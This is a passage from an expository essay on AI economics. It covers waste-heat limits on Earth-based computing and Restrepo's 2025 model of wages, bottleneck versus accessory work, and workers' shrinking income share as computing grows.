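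Waste heat could set a lower limit than sunlight. Nearly all the energy a computer uses ends up as heat, which the Earth has to radiate into space. If 10¹⁶ watts, or 5 percent of the sunlight, came from fusion or from panels in orbit, it would add about 20 watts to every square metre of the planet, compared with roughly 4 from doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. Panels on the ground would add much less, because the ground would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway. Shulman expects the heat limit to push computing into space, where he estimates that the available energy and the capacity to release heat are about 2 billion times greater than on Earth. Computers there could send back drug designs by radio, but robots caring for children on Earth would still release heat here and count toward the limit.

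### What human work would be worth

Restrepo (2025), in *We Wont be Missed*, uses an economic model to work out what would happen to wages. The model assumes that computers can do every kind of valuable work, given enough computing, and that the supply of computing grows without limit. For physical work, "computing" also includes the machines and energy it needs. Each kind of work can come from people or computers:

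work done = human work + computing used / α

Here α is the amount of computing that replaces one unit of human work. It can be very high for a job such as therapy, where a machine may have to make up for not being human.

Restrepo divides work into two kinds. The economy can't keep growing unless bottleneck work, such as producing energy or doing science, grows with it. Accessory work, perhaps fine dining or crafts, can stay the same size without holding anything back. Computers eventually do all the bottleneck work, though people can do some of it alongside them. From then on, an hour of a person's work is valuable because it frees α units of computing for something else. If each unit produces A dollars' worth of goods, the wage is

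w = A × α

If replacing an hour of a nurse's work takes 13 kilowatt-hours of computing, for example, and each kilowatt-hour could earn $2 elsewhere, the nurse earns $26 an hour. Wages for accessory work that computers don't do are lower than this formula gives, because there are already more than enough people to do it.

In the model, the effect of more efficient machines on wages depends on how widely efficiency improves. If engineers halve the computing needed for nursing alone, nurses' pay falls by half. If they halve it for all work, wages stay the same, because each unit of computing produces twice as much and A doubles. The break-even formula, by which a worker who competes with a one-kilowatt machine would earn only $1.13 an hour at the costs calculated above, describes an early stage, when a few machines enter an economy whose prices people still set.

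Restrepo also proves that total wages end up higher than they were before such AI existed. Suppose 1 percent of workers moved to a region without AI, where they could produce as much as they did before AI. Since a competitive economy already arranges work in the most productive way, the move can't raise total output, so these workers must have been producing at least that much before they left. Some groups of workers could still lose, because the proof covers only total wages.

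The proof also fails if AI and people need the same limited resource, as Restrepo points out. Electricity and land are obvious candidates. If data centres outbid a workshop for power, its workers can't simply go back to producing what they used to. The result on total wages is therefore least reliable when power is scarce, unless supply can expand enough for both AI and people.

Even when wages hold up, workers' share of income tends to zero because computing keeps growing while the population doesn't. Restrepo shows that this share can't exceed the computing equivalent of all human work divided by the sum of that amount and all machine computing. At Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per brain, eight billion people are equivalent to 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s. Restrepo, using a 2023 estimate, puts the world's computers at about 10²¹ FLOP/s, which would leave the ceiling on workers' share at nearly 100 percent.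 One planned 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 Rubin accelerators would exceed that computing total at the chips' four-bit rating. A hundred gigawatts of the same chips would reach 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s and lower the ceiling to 80 percent, if memory and software let them do every job. At 10¹⁷ FLOP/s per brain, the ceiling would still be 99.8 percent.

The path to that point depends on whether software or computing power is the scarcer input. If computing power is plentiful and AI takes over each job as soon as the software is good enough, wages in that job can drop suddenly. If computing power is scarce, employers first automate the jobs that need the least of it, and workers have time to move to others. In Restrepo's model, total wages never fall during this slower transition. A shortage of power, turbines or memory chips would therefore delay the gains from AI but give workers more time to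 adjust.
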